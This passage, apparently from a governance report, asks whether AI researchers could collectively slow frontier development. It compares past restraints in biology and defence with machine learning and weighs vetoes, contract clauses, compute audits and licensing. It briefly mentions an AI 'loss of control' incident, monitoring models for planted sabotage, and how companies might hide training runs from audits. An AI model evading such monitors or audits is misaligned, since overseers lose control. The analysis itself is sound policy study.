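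News stories may have had more influence. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, and the other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggested that examples of real scandals might work better than a list of principles. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and some may have refused only because they remembered that Volkswagen was caught.

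The null result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 25 percentage points. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested whether ACM's text had any effect beyond that of a general reminder. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code.

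Most importantly, participants gave up no pay if they chose the ethical option and risked no penalty if they didn't. The experiment therefore can't show how a code enforced by expulsion or loss of a licence would affect people's choices.

### Oaths and honour codes

Taking an oath means making a personal promise, which might bind people more tightly than a text they have only read. An encouraging early result failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students cheated less on a paid puzzle task if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments. Those students claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who had recalled books from school. A decade later, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with a common plan. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference small enough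 to be due to chance.

A related 2012 paper reported that people were more honest on tax and insurance forms if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, its five authors and two colleagues reported that they had tried six times to find the effect and failed. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers found strong evidence of fabricated data in its insurance study.

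Oaths have done better than reminders and signatures. In a 2025 experiment, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who could keep more money by under-reporting their income in a game. Ten oaths significantly improved honesty, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The wording mattered, and neither experts nor the public could predict which oaths would work best.

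Those participants could earn a little extra money by lying in private, moments after promising not to. An engineer who refuses an assignment must openly defy a manager, perhaps years after taking an oath, and may lose a salary. An oath might still help by giving the engineer an accepted reason to refuse, but none of these experiments tested that.

Honour codes at American colleges come closer to a working professional norm, because students often help to run them and offenders face real penalties. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges and found less self-reported cheating at those with honour codes. The strongest influence they measured was how much cheating students saw among their peers. Honest students may choose colleges with honour codes, so the codes may not account for all of the difference. But the findings fit the history of recombinant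 DNA research, where scientists mainly watched each other.

### How scientists learn what to avoid

Scientists often avoid certain research even when no code or oath requires them to. In a study published in 2005, the sociologist Joanna Kempner and two colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities about work they would not do. Unwritten rules constrained these researchers more than formal ones did. Many had discovered a rule only by breaking it, when an editor, a colleague, a journalist or a campaigner objected to something they had published.

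Kempner later studied scientists whose NIH grants members of Congress and a conservative campaign group had attacked in 2003. Many of the grants funded research on sex or drug use. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected an attempt to cancel some of them, but about half of the 82 scientists who answered her survey said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs.

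This is some of the best evidence that disapproval can stop research without a formal penalty, although the scientists had reason to fear for their future funding. But disapproval is a crude method, because it drove people away from useful public health research and let those who merely changed their wording carry on as before. If AI researchers learned that colleagues frowned on "self-improvement", some would stop working on it and others would continue under another name, such as "training efficiency".

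### Why answers and actions differ

People are poor judges of their own courage. In an experiment published in 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked students in Amsterdam to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting others for a study of sensory deprivation. The experimenter had told them that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and asked them to leave this out. They could also report the study anonymously to an ethics committee. Other students only read a description of the situation and predicted what they would do:

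| Response | Predicted by students who only read about it | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Write the statement | 4% | 77% |
| Refuse without reporting the study | 32% | 14% |
| Report the study | 65% | 9% |

These students had no job to lose, and the experimenter, whom they had just met, had little power over them. An engineer would have a manager to answer to and a mortgage to pay, and might lose a visa. But the students had only a few minutes to decide, while staff at an AI company can spend months talking to colleagues and taking legal advice.

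Surveys make refusing dangerous work look easier than it is. Their questions describe the forbidden project plainly, whereas real projects tend to be presented in parts and with a respectable purpose, as drone image analysis was at Google. Respondents risk nothing by giving an admirable answer, and people who care about the subject are more likely to reply.

Surveys can also overstate people's willingness to take part, because some people find out that they would refuse only when they are actually asked. Many American doctors said on a questionnaire that they would help with an execution, yet every anaesthesiologist whom Missouri approached declined.

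Individual survey answers may also understate what people would do as a group. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in their Saudi Arabian sample privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Telling some of them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. AI staff who privately favour a pause might similarly act on that view if they learned that others share it.

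Learning what others plan to do can also discourage people from joining in. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in 2016 and told some of them how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to attend, perhaps because they felt less needed. The conditional pledge has the same free-rider problem. AI researchers considering a stoppage would fear disapproval, as the Saudi men did, and could also leave a burdensome task to others, as the Hong Kong students could. A survey therefore can't assume that each person who joins will bring in another.

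### Measuring readiness to bear a cost

A useful survey would ask staff at frontier developers whether they would stop work on AI capabilities for three months, with the conditions varied at random. Some respondents would read that they would keep their salary, others that they would lose it, and others that they would probably lose their job. The question could also vary how many of their team had already stopped and whether the company could replace them. The answers would show how quickly support falls as people stand to lose more, and whether colleagues' participation makes people more likely to join or more likely to leave it to others.

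*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed surveying staff before launching its pledge, and this design would suit that survey. Reliably distinguishing 30% support from 40% would require about 350 people in each of the two groups. The 1,386 people who have now signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be enough for one or two comparisons, but surveying only them would overstate support among their colleagues.

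A conditional pledge would be more convincing if signers put down real money. An independent trustee could take a $5,000 deposit from each signer and return it to everyone if too few people signed. If enough signed, only those who stopped work would get their money back. The deposit is less than a week's pay for someone earning $300,000, so it would not prove that a person could bear months without a salary. But it would give people who expected to back out a reason not to sign, unlike an ordinary open letter. The trustee would still need a way to check who had stopped work.

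The simplest test is to ask people what they would do and later check what they did. If someone had asked Google's AI researchers in 2025 how they would respond to a classified military contract, they could have checked how many did as they said after the agreement of spring 2026. Researchers could now ask staff at the leading developers what they would do if their company let AI systems design their own successors without human direction, and get permission to contact them again once a company tries it.

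## Comparing the cases: which conditions machine learning meets

Surveys can't settle whether AI staff would really stop work, but the earlier cases offer another way to judge. Practitioners have found a restraint easier to keep when few groups can do the work, when other people can see a breach, when a paymaster or the state punishes it, and when the request is narrow and temporary. It also helps if stopping costs little, if nobody expects a rival to go ahead, if refusers are hard to replace, and if practitioners accept that there is a concrete hazard. The main cases met these eight conditions to very different degrees:

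| Case | Few able groups | Visible breaches | Paymaster or state punishes | Narrow and temporary | Low cost | No rival expected | Hard to replace | Accepted hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held for seven months |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1976 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly kept; two known breaches |
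| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held for a year |
| Embryo editing, from 2015 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held so far |
| US fission secrecy, 1940 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Held |
| Missile defence boycott, 1985–86 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Research continued |
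| Doctors and executions | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Most doctors refused; executions continued |
| Project Maven, 2018 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Google left; others took over |
| Google's classified contract, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Google signed |

### What the successes have in common

Four restraints held outright: the two voluntary pauses in biology, the secrecy over fission and, so far, the agreement on mirror life. In all four, few groups could do the work, and no condition except punishment was entirely missing from any of them. In every case where the norm broke or the work went on regardless, practitioners had reason to expect that someone else would do the work. Having few capable groups was not enough by itself. Only a handful of companies could have supplied the Pentagon with a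 frontier model in 2026, but each had reason to think another would sign.

Punishment seems to matter more the longer a restraint has to last. Biologists kept to the short moratorium of 1974 even though there was no penalty for breaking it. The longer-lasting guidelines, however, fully met only the condition of punishment, because the NIH could withhold money.

Ten cases are too few to prove which conditions cause success. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of them. Some conditions also tend to occur together. If only five laboratories can do an experiment, a rival is less likely to go ahead and a refuser is harder to replace, so we can't tell from the cases which of these three conditions made the difference. Anyone who rates the cases also knows how each one ended, and may be biased toward finding the right conditions in the successes.

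These cases are also famous, and few historians will write about a pause that collapsed within a week or a technology that scientists quietly agreed never to develop. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people may underestimate how common restraint is, partly because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook.

Other comparisons broadly agree with the table. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), an earlier study of nuclear weapons, Maas concluded that norms can slow a weapon's spread when institutions adopt them, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. Grace also included funders' cooperation and the field's size among the factors that seemed to matter at Asilomar. She added the risk of lawsuits and the prospect of legislation, which suggests that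 a state can influence scientists before it punishes anyone.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) draws on nuclear non-proliferation, ethics boards in medical research and export controls. In each, somebody has formal authority to block the work. Sahoo and colleagues chose these examples to support a proposal for AI, so the selection isn't neutral, but all three have lasted for decades, far longer than any of the voluntary pauses.

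### Few developers, with rivals close behind

Machine learning partly meets the first condition, because perhaps a dozen companies would have to agree to a restraint on frontier training. It clearly fails the condition about rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Developers of open-weight models follow some months behind the leaders.

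In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) estimated that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough guesses imply that adding China to a pause would make it last about four times as long.

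Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that close competition is a poor reason to avoid safety rules, although politicians often cite it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and Abiri sees no sense in giving up safety permanently for such a short-lived lead. This is a good argument against government deregulation, but it is less help to a company considering a pause of its own, because others would soon overtake it, judging by the same figures.

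### What outsiders can see

Regulators have relied on the size of training runs to identify dangerous models. Large runs need a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) thought that countries could probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training required many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change.

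It may already be changing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, if each chip achieved 40% of its theoretical maximum of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A run a tenth of that size would need only about 3,200 chips.

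As a result, legal thresholds catch less. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which McCandlish expected to affect his own company more than most others. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a present-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years, and legislators would have to lower the threshold again.

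Scher and colleagues would set the limits much lower. Their proposed treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, they also want to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and to check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. An algorithm can fit in a notebook, so a researcher's colleagues are the people most likely to notice forbidden work.

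In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure concerned most Claude models, so the strongest might have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the most dangerous abilities still require very large runs, inspectors could find those runs. Nesov may well be right, but outsiders can't check without figures for each model.

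They can see little else of what happens inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges this and proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has also let in outside evaluators. But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers. That is plausible, but the same reason would apply to almost anything an inspector needed to know.

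The strongest models may also remain unknown to the public for months. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. For now, machine learning does not meet the condition that breaches be visible, except to the developers' own staff.

### Penalties, costs and the size of the request

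No one who pays for AI research punishes dangerous work as the NIH could punish a careless biologist. Investors want faster progress, and the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing work. Amodei wants Congress to fill part of this gap. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human direction, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

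*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A leading company does have an interest in preserving its lead, which is a reason to give enforcement to someone else. Amodei's proposed law would do so, but a company that helps write the rules can still shape them to suit itself.

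Machine learning could meet the condition about a narrow and temporary request. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to reach an agreed milestone. The promise is precise enough for a violation to be clear, and it ends when the safety work is done, much as biologists ended their moratorium once they had rules. Its main weakness is that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable.

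Anthropic has tried two small restraints on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lotz reports that Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. Nobody outside the company has verified how it used the time, but the delay is evidence that a leading developer can hold back briefly without its rivals' agreement.

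A longer stop would be expensive for AI companies, whereas biologists who gave up mirror bacteria had nothing comparable to lose. Karpf cites reports that Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, saw a potential market worth $30 trillion. Staff who own shares would lose money along with the company. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom".

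### A hazard that practitioners accept

In 2015, Grace judged that well-credentialed biologists had supported action on recombinant DNA more strongly than AI researchers supported action on AI risk, and observed that AI researchers rarely led such efforts. That has changed, and chief scientists and chief executives of leading developers now call for a slower pace. They can cite the attack on Hugging Face as an actual loss of control.

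AI researchers still don't agree on what would go wrong next. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they have no experiment that would settle their main dispute, which is whether a model will stay under control when it is far more capable. They therefore accept the hazard in general but dispute it in each particular case, so machine learning partly meets this condition.

### Researchers' bargaining power as AI automates research

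Kaplan's disclosure also favours researchers in one respect. If progress came mostly from buying more chips, a company could keep improving its models after many of its scientists had left, but it needs people to invent better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress. If a stoppage completely ended a company's algorithmic progress, its overall progress would slow by that share.

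A real stoppage would achieve less, because the company could copy methods from elsewhere and tune the ones it had. Algorithms are also easy to take to another company, so a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a competitor may speed up the work there, even without bringing any files.

The larger threat to researchers' bargaining power is that AI may soon do the inventing. AI already writes most of the code at leading developers. But in October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind.

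If everyone who does that steering stopped at once, only about 12% of the usual changes could go ahead. This doesn't mean that Google needs 88% of its engineers, because one person can direct several AI agents. Automation therefore weakens a small group of objectors long before it makes the whole workforce unnecessary. If a tenth of the engineers refused a project, the rest might be able to take over their agents fairly quickly.

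A month later, Google's own AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He described recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true if AI now matters to many steps of the work but has not yet pushed the overall pace above its earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu also had a product to promote, whereas the October report assessed risk.

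*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller partly because engineering is just one part of the labour, researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and better data.

If engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, a company could lose three-eighths of them and still get as much engineering done as a full staff would without AI. A strike could still hurt the company, because its rivals have the same tools and it would get three-eighths less engineering done than a rival of equal size. Companies can therefore replace individual researchers but would struggle to replace them all at once, and this will remain true only while AI needs people to direct it. McCandlish expects AI to take on more of the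 research into algorithms, which would end the scarcity of skill that gives staff their strongest position.

Staff have most influence when several companies want to hire them. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become "much more interested" in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Even so, a recruit who asks for a specific protection before signing a contract is in a better position than an employee who asks during a dispute.

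### Four designs and one training run

Suppose a company plans a three-month training run to produce a model that will help design its successor. Its 40 safety staff object that they can't yet monitor such a model reliably. Managers listen, disagree and order the run to begin in two weeks. In California, the staff could report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, but the company could still start the run on time. Four changes might give the objection more force.

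Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to give a body formal power to veto the military or abusive use of AI. The body could act only when a case crossed a predefined threshold, such as a credible plan to use the system in weapons. Members would decide collectively, the other side could appeal, and rules would protect members from retaliation. Universities could write such vetoes into their contracts, and funders could make them a condition of grants, without waiting for a treaty. Members from the communities most exposed to the harm would have the same voting power as technical experts.

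Their mathematical model is less persuasive than the design. They assume that responsibility passes along a chain of *n* decision-makers, each of whom coordinates with the next with probability *α*, and that the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*. With six people and *α* at 0.95, this is about 13%. They also assume that competition leaves organisations with a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of harm that even the most thorough ethics review prevents, about 2%. A veto does dramatically better in the model because they assume that everyone obeys it, setting enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto requires.

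As proposed, the veto would not help the 40 objectors. It covers the transfer and deployment of technology and deliberately exempts inquiry, so it could take effect only after the company had trained the model. The company would have to extend it, for example by barring any run meant to automate AI research until monitoring software catches a set share of planted sabotage attempts. If a committee then found that the software had failed, managers would have to appeal or wait. It is less obvious who should speak for the affected community when everyone is a possible victim.

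A committee that depends on the company is also fragile. Google's managers dropped their weapons pledge when it became inconvenient, and a board of directors could abolish a committee's veto in the same way. Sahoo and colleagues also recognise the opposite danger, that hostile interests might capture the committee. Requiring outside trustees to consent to any change in its powers would make it harder to abolish, but investors might be reluctant to fund a company whose main activity outsiders could stop.

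**Safety duties in employment contracts.** A contract could require the company to complete named tests before a run and let employees refuse to work on the run until those tests are done, without losing pay or shares. Google DeepMind's union organisers have asked for a broader right of this kind. In the example, the 40 employees would invoke the clause and keep their jobs, but the company could still start the run on schedule by giving their tasks to other engineers or to AI agents.

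The clause would have more effect if it applied to a step that the company couldn't reassign. If every contract said that a training run needed the head of safety's written approval, the engineers who launch runs could also refuse, because starting one without approval would breach their own contracts. A court would probably award damages for a breach rather than halt a run, and the company could offer new recruits a weaker contract. But each company can adopt such terms alone, which avoids the competition-law problem of an agreement between rivals, and recruits can compare terms between companies.

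**Conditions set by funders and cloud providers.** A cloud provider that rents chips to the company can see when a large job starts and stop it. It could require customers to show that their safety staff had approved any run above a certain size. In the example, the provider would find no approval on file and withhold the chips. This is about as close as machine learning could come to the NIH's control of grants.

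The provider needs to know what a job is for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips, classify each use as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade them. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as a three-month run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs. Audits could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down overall but miss a specific run that its safety staff feared.

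Providers also have little incentive to impose the condition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google invest in AI developers or compete with them, and each would lose revenue by refusing a customer that another would serve. Developers with their own data centres could ignore the condition. Investors could attach a similar one to their funding, but they have usually funded developers to move quickly, and a publicly traded company has thousands of shareholders who would need to agree.

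**Professional standards backed by statute.** A law could forbid runs of a defined kind unless a qualified safety engineer had approved them in writing. An engineer who approved a run that failed the profession's standard could lose their licence, and a company that started a run without approval would face penalties. In the example, the head of safety refuses to sign, and any replacement who approved the run would also risk their licence. Of the four designs, only this one would also stop a domestic rival from starting an identical run.

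The law would need to define the run by its purpose as well as its size, since a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations alone would exempt many capable models. Companies would then have a reason to disguise the purpose, so the regulator would need people inside them. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this if they reported to the regulator and the company couldn't redact their findings. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm. Keeping that liability would discourage managers from assuming that their responsibility ends with a signature.

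No law of this kind could stop a developer abroad, and safety engineers who feared for their licences might refuse every difficult case. A refusal could therefore expire after 90 days unless the regulator renewed it. This would give the safety staff three months to get their monitoring working. If Scher and colleagues are right about how far behind the nearest Chinese company is, a single refusal would also use up about half of the American lead.
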